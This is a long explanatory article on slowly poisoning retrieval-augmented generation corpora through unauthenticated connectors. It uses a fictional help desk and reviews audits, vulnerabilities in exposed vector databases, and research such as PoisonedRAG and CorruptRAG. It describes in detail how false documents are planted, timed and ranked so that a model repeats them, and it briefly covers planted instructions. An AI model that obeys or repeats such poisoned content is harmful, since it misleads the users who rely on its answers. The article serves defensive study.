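# Slow Poisoning of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Through Unauthenticated Connectors

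## How documents enter a retrieval system and shape its answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that software fetches from a document collection when the question is asked. Without them, the model can draw only on its training, which ends at some date and covers little of what a company keeps private. An organisation that wants answers about last week's prices or its own returns policy therefore supplies the relevant text along with the question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists Bing, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the products that work this way.

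The document collection is called the *corpus*, and anyone who can add to it can influence the system's answers. A *poisoned document* is one that somebody adds to the corpus or alters there to make the system give a false or slanted answer. In *slow poisoning*, an attacker adds these documents a few at a time over weeks, so that no single day's additions look unusual. The documents enter through a *connector*, which is software that copies content into the corpus from a source such as a website, mailbox, wiki or shared drive. An *unauthenticated connector* accepts content without verifying who wrote or sent it.

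### A fictional help desk

A fictional company's help-desk assistant uses RAG to answer customers from a corpus of 200,000 passages. Connectors add 2,000 documents a day, mostly short tickets and forwarded mail, and about 5 of them concern refunds. Old tickets expire after roughly three months, which keeps the corpus size steady. The assistant retrieves 5 passages for each question.

A company gives customers 30 days to return a purchase for a full refund, and an attacker wants its assistant to tell them they have 14. The attacker cannot alter the model or read the corpus, but can submit text through one connector that does not check senders. The attacker uses it to add one false document a day for six weeks, 42 in all.

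The false documents are a small share of everything the system takes in but a much larger share of the new documents about refunds. One document is 0.05 per cent of a day's intake, and if each false document fills one passage, all 42 make up about 0.02 per cent of the corpus. But only about 210 genuine documents about refunds arrive over the same six weeks, so one in six of the new documents on that subject is false.

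### From source to stored passage

An employee might save a genuine 700-token refund notice as a PDF in a folder that one of the connectors monitors. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models process text.) The connector would copy the file at the next synchronisation. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a commercial version of this step, in which Amazon's Bedrock service fetches PDF files from cloud storage, then parses, splits, embeds and stores them according to settings the operator chose beforehand. None of these operations checks whether the file's statements are true.

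Software then converts the file to plain text. The system for regulatory filings in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) uses optical character recognition or structured extraction, and labels the pieces with metadata such as the exhibit and the year of the case. Metadata matters because conversion usually loses the details a person would use to judge where a file came from, such as the sender's address, the folder, or the name of the last editor, unless the software records them separately.

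The system then splits each document into *passages*, the pieces it stores and fetches as units (the technical literature mostly calls them chunks). *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives their typical length as 100 to 1,000 tokens. The Bedrock set-up used 300 tokens, with a 20 per cent overlap between neighbours. The 700-token notice therefore becomes three passages, each sharing 60 tokens with the next, so a sentence at a cut has a fair chance of appearing whole in one of them. *Confundo* (2026) says that documents are split to keep a single entry from holding too much. However, splitting can also separate related information. The third passage may hold an exception to a rule in the first, and a search can return either without the other.

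An embedding model converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have embeddings that lie close together. The model processes each passage independently, so if another passage in the corpus contradicts the refund notice, neither embedding reflects the contradiction.

The embeddings go into a vector database, which can search them by closeness. *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, stores identifiers and metadata there with each passage. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, point out that all this indexing happens offline, separately from answering questions. A false document only has to get through once to be available to every later question until it expires or somebody removes it.

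### Finding the closest passages

When a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes, the system converts her question into an embedding too. It normally uses the same model for questions and passages so that their embeddings share one space. Zou and colleagues also allow for two models trained together, one for questions and one for texts. The system scores passages by their similarity to the question and keeps the *k* highest. The operator sets *k*; the help desk uses 5, which is also the main setting in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

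A common score is *cosine similarity*. If one pictures two embeddings as arrows from the same starting point, it is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles, and negative when they point apart. For embeddings *a* and *b*,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line, the dot product, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The customer's question is (3, 4), which has length 5, and we compare it with three passages whose embeddings are invented.

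| Passage | Embedding | Dot product with (3, 4) | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine refund rule, 30 days | (4, 3) | 24 | 5 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| False refund rule, 14 days | (5, 12) | 63 | 13 | 63 / 65 = 0.97 |
| Office parking | (12, −5) | 16 | 13 | 16 / 65 = 0.25 |

The parking passage drops out, as it should. The two refund passages come out almost level, and by the standard of the search that is right too, since both are about the deadline for refunds. Other invented numbers would have put the genuine rule ahead. What the score measures is nearness of subject, and truth does not enter into the formula anywhere. (Some systems rank by the dot product alone. Embeddings of greater length then gain an advantage, here 63 against 24, unless the software first scales them all to the same length.)

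Vector databases use approximate search, which *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes as a tradeoff between accuracy and latency. The system for regulatory filings combines embeddings with keyword matching, then uses a second model to re-rank the results. It always returns the same passages for the same question. Operators like this because it makes faults easier to trace, but if a false passage ranks at the top for a particular wording, it will do so for everyone who uses that wording as long as the corpus stays the same.

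### From passages to an answer

The software now joins the five passages and the question into one prompt, with an instruction to answer from that context, and the language model writes the reply. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, note that the reply draws on both the model's training and the passages. How much the training helps depends on the question. If a passage misstates the capital of France, the model has learned a good deal that contradicts it. But the model has probably learned nothing about a private company's returns policy, so the five passages are its only evidence.

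Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from this design that a poisoned text has to meet. It must be among the *k* passages that the search returns (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The 200,000 passages therefore protect the help desk much less than their number suggests, because nearly all of them concern something else and never compete for the five places. The false documents have to outrank genuine passages about refund deadlines, and how many are needed has to be determined by experiment.

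### Corpus poisoning and its neighbours

The attack on the help desk is *corpus poisoning*, which changes the documents. Arzanipour and colleagues stress that the attacker modifies neither the retriever (the search component) nor the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that the attacker does not need access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

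In *training-data poisoning*, an attacker slips samples into the data a developer uses to train a model, and training carries their effect into those weights. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also distinguishes conventional data poisoning, which affects learned parameters, from poisoning a RAG corpus, which can change answers without retraining. Zou and colleagues observe that compromising the model is hard when the operator uses one that a large company such as Meta or Google released. Far more people can send a document to a help desk. To repair the damage, the fictional company can delete 42 documents, if it can find them, and the next search will no longer return them. A company whose model learned from bad data has to retrain the model, replace it, or try to undo the learning.

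*Prompt injection* is easy to confuse with corpus poisoning because it can arrive in the same documents. The attacker plants an instruction, such as a command to disregard the operator's rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through a single channel, so that text meant only as data can act as a command. A false refund notice contains no command and states a deadline of 14 days in the same kind of sentence that genuine notices use to state 30. A scanner for hidden instructions would not detect it, and a model that reliably ignored every instruction in every document could still repeat the wrong deadline.

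Official vocabularies blur the distinction between planting false information and planting instructions. NIST uses "data poisoning" for training data and classifies "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection, which it defines by the attacker's control over resources that the model takes in at run time. MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack techniques covers both false information and planted instructions under *RAG Poisoning*. In August, the security organisation OWASP (2026) published a new list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the list has separate entries for prompt injection, for data and model poisoning, and for vector and embedding weaknesses, but none named corpus poisoning. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does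 separate the two, treating poisoning before retrieval as one point of attack and instructions inside the retrieved text as another. A claim that a product resists "RAG poisoning" is therefore unclear unless the vendor specifies which of these it tested.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually sum up such attacks in one figure, the *attack success rate*: the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. In the notation of Zou and colleagues, the attacker picks *M* questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and wants the answer Rᵢ to question Qᵢ. With the poisoned documents in the corpus,

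attack success rate = (1/*M*) × Σ 1[answer to Qᵢ = Rᵢ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it does not. If an assessor puts 20 refund questions to the help desk and 13 of the replies say 14 days, the rate is 65 per cent. A reply of 60 days would count as a failure of the attack, although it misleads the customer just as surely. The assessor would also want to put the same 20 questions to a clean copy of the corpus, because an outdated notice might already have been producing some of the wrong answers.

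An attack's success rate counts only the targeted questions. If 1 per cent of customers' questions are about refunds, an attack that succeeds on all of them leaves the other answers unchanged and lowers the assistant's overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. The assistant can therefore seem to work well even when the attack's success rate is high.

Definitions of a successful poisoning attack also vary. Arzanipour and colleagues count an attack as successful if the search returns at least one poisoned document for the question, whatever the model then writes. If false passages had reached the top five results for 18 of the 20 refund questions, the attack's success rate at the help desk would be 90 per cent by that definition and 65 per cent by the other.

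The choice of questions matters at least as much. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on a fixed set of questions known in advance from attacks on any future question about a topic. The attacker who targets the help desk faces the second case, because nobody can list beforehand all the ways customers will ask about refunds. A rate from an experiment in which the attacker knew the exact questions may therefore overstate what the same number of documents would achieve here. Xu and colleagues also warn against directly ranking headline rates from different studies, because the attackers in those studies have different targets, budgets and knowledge.

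## What a connector checks and what it leaves unchecked

The attacker at the fictional help desk relies on a connector that does not check senders. Most real connectors do check something, and it is easy to credit that check with more than it covers. Anyone assessing a connector needs separate answers to four questions about an incoming document:

- Who sent it? (authentication)
- May that sender put documents here? (authorisation)
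- Is the text still what the sender sent? (integrity)
- Are its statements correct? (truth)

Passing one of these checks doesn't show that the next would pass. If the help desk's software confirms that a refund notice came from Ana in the warehouse, it still has to check whether warehouse staff may publish refund rules. Software can get this step wrong. Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations run on their own servers, had a flaw in its permission checks that let people change files in RAG knowledge bases without authorisation. CodeAnt AI's *CVE-2026-28788* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10.

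Even if Ana has permission, her text can change on its way into the corpus. Encryption stops anyone from altering it on the network, but the connector's conversion code runs after decryption, and a bug there can drop or rearrange what she wrote.

An unaltered notice from an authorised sender can also be false. Ana may be mistaken, a thief may have her password, or she may be the attacker. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which proposes limits on how soon new documents become retrievable, therefore allows for compromised trusted sources. It cites an earlier experiment that used false numerical claims, the same kind of claim as a 14-day return period. In that experiment, an insider held valid signing credentials, and a defence that admitted documents on proof of origin alone did no better than no defence.

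Content without a verified author can still be accurate. For example, an anonymous customer can correctly report that a page on the company's site is out of date. An operator who rejects everything without a verified author also loses accurate reports like this.

### A proper login to a wiki that anyone can edit

The help desk might also collect pages from a community wiki where anyone can open an account. The operator registers the connector with the wiki and receives a credential, which the connector presents at each synchronisation over an encrypted connection. This connection is authenticated in both directions, so the wiki can identify the program reading its pages and the connector can confirm that it has reached the right server. But neither check identifies the person who changed "30" to "14" on the returns page last night, so the connector is still unauthenticated.

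Commercial designs work in much the same way. *eSapiens* (2025) describes a RAG platform with more than twenty connectors for Outlook, SharePoint, Google Docs, Slack and other services. Each connector needs a single authorisation, either through OAuth (a standard that lets one program use another service's data without the user's password) or through a service account (a login that belongs to a program). The connector records an author, a time and access permissions for every file, but it copies the author's name from the source. On an open wiki, that name is one somebody made up when registering an account. The platform picks up changes every one to five minutes, so a false edit can enter the corpus before any other editor has seen it. Because the platform keeps every version of a document, an operator can restore the earlier text once somebody notices the false edit.

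Amazon Bedrock similarly verifies that whoever starts an ingestion job has permission to do so, according to AWS's *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*. It then ingests the files in the storage folder, regardless of who wrote them. AWS warns that crawling a public website may also bring in content that an attacker planted there.

A closed workspace reduces the problem, because an outsider first needs an account, but does not remove it. In August 2024, security researchers disclosed a weakness in Slack AI, which answers questions from a workspace's messages. Schneider (2026) recounts in *RAG security* that the attacker had to be a member of the workspace, but that Slack AI could, by design, use a message in any public channel as context for any colleague's question. The researchers planted instructions, but a logged-in member with permission to post could have planted a false statement about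 refunds in the same way. Slack patched the weakness the day it acknowledged it and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Schneider complains more broadly that security teams scrutinise users' questions but trust documents because they are internal, although both end up in the same prompt.

### What each channel verifies

*RAGOps* (2025), an account of how to run RAG systems, lists the usual ways to bring in content, including crawlers, programs that watch a folder for new files, regular polling, and webhooks (automatic messages from one system to another when something changes). The table below describes common set-ups. Operators can make most of them stricter.

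| Channel | What is usually verified | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | The server holds a valid certificate for the domain name | The domain has the same owner as when the operator chose it, and the page's editors are honest |
| Open upload endpoint | File type and size | Only well-meaning people will find and use the address |
| Unsigned webhook | The message has the expected format | The message came from the system it names |
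| Shared mailbox | The mail reached the right address; sometimes, that the sender's domain is genuine | The named person wrote it, and any forwarded text matches the original |
| Support tickets | An email address or a customer login | What customers and agents wrote about company policy is correct |
| Shared drive | The connector's login and its permission to read the folder | Everyone with editing rights may set policy, and nobody has stolen an account |
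| Third-party feed | The feed's address, perhaps a subscription key | The publisher checks its contributors |
| Direct write to the vector database | A login and a permission, if the operator switched them on | The text went through the normal intake, and its embedding belongs to it |

A connector can widen a permission without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a customer might open a support ticket that says "your colleague told me I only had 14 days." The ticketing system may have verified her login, but the company gave her permission only to ask for help. Once a connector copies her ticket into the same corpus as the returns policy, the retrieval system can also use it to answer somebody else's question about refunds. Tickets and forwarded mail make up most of the help desk's intake, so most of it comes from people nobody asked to state policy.

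Operators usually accept weak checking of third-party feeds in return for speed. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studies AI agents for security work, which draw on exploit databases, blogs and community advisories. These sources are detailed and up to date but often loosely curated, and a slower, fully checked source would be less useful to the agents.

*VectorSmuggle* (2026) describes the protections that vector databases share: logins and permissions on the interface, encryption of data in transit and in storage, and logs of who queried what. So even with all of them switched on, a program with valid credentials can store a passage that never went through a connector, and these controls will treat it like any other.

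### The Ask Astro audit

*Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, examines a working system that mixes several of these channels. Ask Astro is an open-source chatbot that gives technical support for Astronomer, a tool for managing workflows in the scheduling software Apache Airflow. The auditors chose it partly because it is well built and carefully documented. Its developers also offer it as a model for others, so its weaknesses are likely to appear elsewhere.

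Ask Astro collects official documentation, the company blog, code that users submit to a public registry, GitHub discussions of Airflow problems, and Stack Overflow threads. It downloads all of this from the right servers over encrypted connections, but strangers wrote a good part of it. Trail of Bits found that the system gave community discussions and user-submitted code the same authority as official documentation, except that it skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower.

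The later steps do not make up for this because, like the search itself, they select only for relevance. A language model rewords each question in two further ways, a second service re-ranks the documents the search finds, and a model discards those it classifies as irrelevant.

Trail of Bits reported four problems and rated one as high severity. Ask Astro did not detect when a source disappeared. An attacker with several fake accounts could post an entire discussion on a forum shortly before a scheduled collection and delete it once the system had copied it. The forum's moderators would then find nothing, but the copy would stay in the corpus until somebody reviewed the database by hand. The auditors attribute this mainly to Ask Astro being a demonstration, without the moderation a company would need in production, and they describe no fix.

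One finding, rated low, concerned the code Ask Astro used to turn GitHub discussions into text. A step meant to strip boilerplate could remove far more, so a later comment could delete earlier ones from the stored copy. The code also joined comments without reliably marking where each one ended, so a single comment could imitate a whole discussion, including replies from Astronomer's staff. The developers have fixed this. The rating seems low for anyone who plans to rank documents by author, because the author's name was part of the text and a stranger could forge it.

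Neither of the remaining two problems would let an attacker plant false documents. A bug in the software that Ask Astro used to query its database, Weaviate, could expose private documents if a public and an internal chatbot shared one database. The bug gave only read access, and Weaviate's client library now contains a fix. A user could also make the rewording step produce a great deal of text, which would run up costs but would not make the chatbot give false answers. Astronomer told the auditors that it limits the rate of requests in production.

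### Sources that change, and sources that vanish

Trail of Bits compares its poisoning findings to two attacks described in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). In *split-view poisoning*, a source changes after somebody has approved it. In *front-running*, an attacker posts content just before a scheduled collection, so the collector copies it before moderators can react. The paper is about training data, but both attacks depend only on how software collects documents.

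Their split-view cases come from large image collections. The maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. Some owners let their domain names lapse in the meantime, and anyone can then buy those names and serve new content from the old addresses. For 60 dollars, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either of two collections with hundreds of millions of images. They bought six lapsed domains for each of ten collections and obtained valid security certificates for all of them. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned only error messages. A connector that crawls the web can therefore make a valid encrypted connection to a domain that has changed hands.

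The downloader could detect the change with a *cryptographic hash*, a short value that comes out differently if the file differs at all. The maintainer computes the hash of the original file, and the downloader computes it again and compares. Carlini and colleagues tested this check on a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but 1.8 million of those no longer matched, so a strict check would have discarded about 62 per cent of the surviving images. The researchers found no signs of the attack in the same collection, so most of the mismatches were presumably harmless resizing and re-encoding. A strict check would be even harder for RAG operators to use, since they collect many pages again precisely because they expect the content to change.

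The researchers used Wikipedia as their example of front-running. Volunteers undo most vandalism, but many datasets use periodic copies of the encyclopedia, which keep any vandalism present when an article is copied. The copying follows a regular order, so the researchers could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour. They used these predictions and records of how long editors take to undo changes to estimate that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the copies of 6.5 per cent of English articles. The median estimate across 35 other languages was 8.2 per cent. The researchers made no edits themselves. They acknowledge that limits on rapid editing and bans on offenders would lower the real figure. Repeated attempts on a chosen article would raise the chance of getting a malicious edit into its copy.

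Carlini and colleagues propose, as one remedy, holding each copy back while trusted editors review it. On English Wikipedia, waiting a day would let editors undo about 90 per cent of the edits they eventually revert, compared with 50 per cent after five minutes. The delay helps only if somebody recognises the bad edit. Carlini and colleagues concede that it may fail when an attacker makes small changes over time that look valid to a human reviewer, which closely resembles slow poisoning.

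For RAG, defending against one of these attacks can make the other easier. A connector that copies a page only once is safe from later changes to that page, but it keeps a planted page long after the source has deleted it. A connector that returns every hour and follows deletions removes a planted page soon after the source deletes it, but it also accepts each new version of a page because somebody approved an earlier one.

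The GitHub finding fits the split-view label only loosely, because the source did not have to change after approval. A person reading GitHub could see different discussions from those the software retrieved at the same moment, so an operator who checks sources in a browser would miss the difference.

Both of Carlini's attacks evade a person who checks the content. At the help desk, nobody compares tickets with the returns policy before or after the connector copies them, so the attacker can leave each false notice at its source for weeks and doesn't need to time the attack.

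### Exposed databases and missing logins

An attacker who can write to the vector database does not need a connector. In April 2025 UpGuard (2025) surveyed 1,170 installations of Chroma, an open-source vector database, that anyone could reach over the internet. Without a login, 406 (35 per cent) returned data. The rest refused access or were empty, so the share with no protection may be higher. Most of the open ones looked like experiments, but others held material that seemed to supply real chatbots, including one full of customer support conversations. Chroma leaves authentication off unless the operator enables it, and without it strangers can change documents as well as read them. In a demonstration, UpGuard added misleading documents and removed correct ones.

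Later counts are less informative. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* repeats a figure from the security company TrendAI of 2,500 Chroma servers reachable between September and December 2025, but the figure does not show how many lacked a login. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) reports exposed installations of Qdrant, Weaviate, Milvus and other search databases, including one that contained documents about uranium mining, but gives no totals. Orca Security, which sells tools for finding such exposures, found an open database behind a support-ticket system. It blames products that developers set up for local experiments and then put into service without turning on authentication.

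Some RAG products had login turned off by default. Up to version 1.5.4 of LightRAG, an open-source RAG program, anyone who could reach a server with the default settings could upload or delete documents. OSV's *CVE-2026-61808* (2026) rates this flaw 9.8 out of 10 and lists a mitigation in a preliminary release, 1.5.5rc1. OSV's *CVE-2026-61740* (2026) records that even when operators had set an access key, outsiders could bypass it in one configuration and upload documents, until version 1.5.4 fixed the flaw.

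Other systems had a login that did not cover every way in. Milvus made its full interface, including the functions that change data, available without authentication on a second network port. Its developers fixed this in versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26190*. In mcp-memory-service, which stores documents and memories for AI agents, authentication protected the functions that handled memories but none of the seven that handled documents, as SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-50027* explains. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) attributes Chroma's flaw to when one version of the server carried out authentication, and warns that outsiders could run their own code on the server.

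Some flaws let outsiders read stored documents but not change them. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-85671* describes one in QAnything 2.0.0, a question-answering program. An attacker can't poison a corpus through such a flaw alone, but can read the genuine refund passages and learn what the false ones have to outrank.

One of two 2026 disclosures involving large consultancies concerned Deloitte's AI Assist for Customer. It had unauthenticated interfaces through which an outsider who knew certain additional parameters could read or add to the RAG corpus. Deloitte restricted access and enforced authentication on 25 March. MITRE's *Deloitte AI Assist for Customer unauthenticated RAG corpus read and write* (2026) lists no known exploitation and rates the flaw medium severity, at 4.8 or 6.3 depending on the version of the scoring system.

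On 28 February an automated agent from CodeWall, a security start-up, found 22 interfaces that required no login in Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform. A further flaw in one of them gave it read and write access to the production database, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The database held 3.68 million passages for retrieval and 95 editable sets of instructions that governed how Lilli behaved. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that the attack took two hours and 20 dollars' worth of computing. These figures come from CodeWall, and they describe what it could reach. McKinsey said it had fixed the problem and had no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else had accessed client data, according to Outpost24's *How an AI Agent Hacked McKinsey’s AI Platform*.

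None of these disclosures includes a case of somebody secretly planting false documents. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an investigator could easily miss one altered refund notice among millions of passages, and a system without logins cannot record who wrote it. Operators can close most of these gaps by updating the software and requiring a login, but neither step stops a false support ticket, which enters through a connector that is working as designed.

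## How few false documents can change an answer

A false ticket that gets past a connector is one passage among the help desk's 200,000. It changes an answer only if it meets Zou and colleagues' two conditions: the search must return it, and the model must answer from it rather than from the genuine passages returned with it.

An attack almost always fails if the search doesn't return its texts or if those texts don't lead the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues tested texts that matched the question closely enough to fill all five search results but stated no answer, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 3 per cent of the questions. When they used texts that were optimised to produce the false answer but that the search never returned, the figure was 2 per cent.

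### One passage in five

One false passage is 0.0005 per cent of the help desk's corpus, but if the system retrieves it as one of the five passages for a question about refunds, it is 20 per cent of the material the model receives.

Zou and colleagues measured the effect of that second share by controlling how many of the five passages were false. The table gives the percentage of questions in each of three public question sets for which Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer.

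| False passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 44 |
| 2 | 76 | 64 | 65 |
| 3 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

A single false passage succeeded about half the time, although four others were retrieved with it. The other four often don't contain the answer, which helps explain this result. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model check the top five passages for 50 queries from Natural Questions, with no poison in the corpus. For most queries, fewer than three of the five were relevant, so a false passage may compete with only one or two relevant passages, or none.

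Retrieving more passages dilutes the false ones, but weakens the attack only slowly. When Zou and colleagues raised *k*, the number of passages retrieved, from 5 to 50 on HotpotQA, the five false texts made up about 10 per cent of the context and the attack still succeeded on 41 per cent of the questions.

### Five texts in a corpus of millions

Those measurements come from PoisonedRAG, released as a preprint in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Most later work on the subject builds on it. Each of the three question sets has its own corpus, with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA, and 8.8 million passages from web pages for MS MARCO. The researchers picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five false texts per question. Their attacker could neither read the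 corpus nor query the model.

The attack succeeded on 88 to 99 per cent of the questions across eight language models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, when the attacker knew nothing about the retriever. Without the attack, the default system answered 70 to 83 per cent correctly. Access to the retriever's parameters usually raised the success rate slightly but sometimes lowered it. Across three retrievers (Contriever, a version of it tuned on MS MARCO, and ANCE), the lowest success rate was 83 per cent.

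The size of the corpus hardly mattered. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack's success rate on the Natural Questions set fell from 97 to 95 per cent.

Two more elaborate designs, Self-RAG and CRAG, assess the retrieved passages before relying on them. The attack still succeeded on 73 to 87 per cent of the questions, because these designs mostly check for relevance and the false texts were relevant. It succeeded somewhat less often, on 52 to 72 per cent of the questions, against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering.

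The attack also left little trace elsewhere. In a test with 1,000 other questions picked at random, the false texts turned up in the results for 0.3 per cent of them and changed none of the answers. (Random questions are a poor guide to closely related ones, which *Bounded Provisional Visibility* examines.)

### One document instead of five

Zhang and colleagues object that planting five texts per question takes a lot of effort and makes the attack easier to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses only one. The attacker again has no access to the corpus, the retriever or the model's parameters, but does know the correct answer, which any user can get by asking the system. The document is designed so that the model bases its answer on it rather than on the genuine passages retrieved with it.

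CorruptRAG succeeded on 84 to 98 per cent of the questions in the same three sets, tested with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. When Zhang and colleagues limited PoisonedRAG to one text for comparison, it succeeded on 52 to 83 per cent. The search returned both kinds of text nearly every time, so the difference must come from the second condition, what the model does with the retrieved passage.

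In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, one false text was enough for PoisonedRAG to succeed on at least half the questions. This doesn't really support their claim that PoisonedRAG is effective only when false texts outnumber correct ones. They do show that a single document can match the rates that PoisonedRAG needed five documents to reach.

They also tested a defence that strengthens the correct evidence in the context. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of the single PoisonedRAG text from 69 to 14 per cent, but CorruptRAG's rate fell only from 97 to 80 per cent. More genuine evidence works well against a document that merely contradicts it, but less well against one designed with that evidence in mind.

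### Undefended systems in 2026

Those models are all old now. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG's texts on three open models from 2024, with 100 questions per set, five retrieved passages and no defence. The table shows how many of the 100 replies contained the attacker's answer.

| Model | Questions | No false texts | One per question | Five per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
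| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 17 | 60 | 96 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 2 | 64 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 8 | 57 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 19 | 80 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 5 | 72 | 98 |

The figures in the first column are above zero because a model can name the attacker's answer by mistake or in passing. Otherwise, the results match the pattern in PoisonedRAG. A model with nearly nine times as many parameters did about as badly as the small one.

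Dahal and Xiong then looked at why five texts work better than one. On HotpotQA, the five false texts took all five places, so no genuine passage reached the model. In each of the 96 successful cases, at least one of the false texts would have produced the attacker's answer by itself. This suggests that the extra documents work mainly by crowding out genuine passages, and less by adding weight to the false claim.

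Another attack used false passages meant to mislead only in combination with a genuine one. This rarely worked. In 311 attempts against Llama-3-8B, 27 replies contained the attacker's answer, and only 7 of those depended on both passages. There were none with the 70B model.

Using fewer false documents can make an attack easier to detect. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that makes the system decline to answer when the gaps between retrieval scores look abnormal. On HotpotQA, at a setting meant to flag 1 per cent of clean questions, it intercepted 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one false text per question. It intercepted none of the 96 that used five, because there were no genuine passages left for the false ones to stand out from.

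*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a filter that removes suspicious groups of passages. With the filter on, three attacks succeeded against GPT-5 on 0 to 13 per cent of the questions. These low rates mostly reflect the filter, which removed 87 to 100 per cent of the false passages. When it removed 87 per cent, GPT-5's replies still contained the attacker's answer for 10 per cent of the questions, so it would be rash to assume that a newer model is immune.

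### What attack success rate hides

Dahal and Xiong's main complaint is about the measure itself. An evaluation of a defence typically counts the attacks that it stops. They instead saved four replies to every question, from the clean corpus and from the poisoned one, each with the defence off and on, and kept the question, the model and the attacker's answer the same. This shows replies changing in both directions. Let *P* be the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer from the reply to the poisoned corpus, and *J* the share on which it introduces that answer where it had been absent. The net reduction is

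*N* = *P* − *J*

and a count of stopped attacks reports only *P*.

TrustRAG is a published defence that filters the retrieved passages and then has the model reconcile the rest with what it learned in training. On HotpotQA with one false text per question, the researchers' adaptation of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of the 60 affected replies but introduced it into 20 others. A vendor could truthfully say that its product had stopped a third of the successful attacks, even though the number of replies containing the attacker's answer was still 60.

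Subtracting the clean-corpus results doesn't fix the measure, because TrustRAG also raised the number of replies containing the attacker's answer on the clean corpus, from 17 to 29. The gap between poisoned and clean narrowed from 43 to 31, but this apparent 12-point improvement comes entirely from worse replies on the clean corpus.

However, all of these counts use the standard measure, string matching, which scores a reply as a success for the attacker if the false answer appears anywhere in it. A help-desk reply such as "one ticket mentions 14 days, but the policy is 30" would count. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 replies that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 removals but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. So TrustRAG did some good here, which string matching also did not detect.

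A second language model then rescored the replies by whether they endorsed the false answer. With one false text on HotpotQA and no defence, the count fell from 60 to 35, with 9 replies uncertain. With five false texts, it fell from 96 to 77, with 10 uncertain. TrustRAG now did well, reducing endorsements from 35 to 11. Instructing the model to be careful about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Operators might use such an instruction because it is easy to add.

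This probably doesn't lower PoisonedRAG's results much. Zou and colleagues checked replies from five models by hand, and in the main setting their counts differed from string matching by at most five points. The inflation seems to depend on the model and the length of its replies. It may also affect the GuardRAG figures. Under one attack on Natural Questions, 13 per cent of GPT-5's replies contained the attacker's answer and 99 per cent contained the correct one, so at least 12 per cent contained both. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a reply only if it contains the attacker's answer and omits the one it is meant to replace.

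When the judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement, it matched human readers' verdicts in 64 of 69 cases, but its verdicts were often uncertain. It could not determine whether TrustRAG's reply was correct for 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions, so it is still unclear whether the system remains useful with that defence. The defences were also adaptations of the originals.

### Benchmark questions and a company's corpus

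The help desk differs from these experiments in ways that pull in opposite directions.

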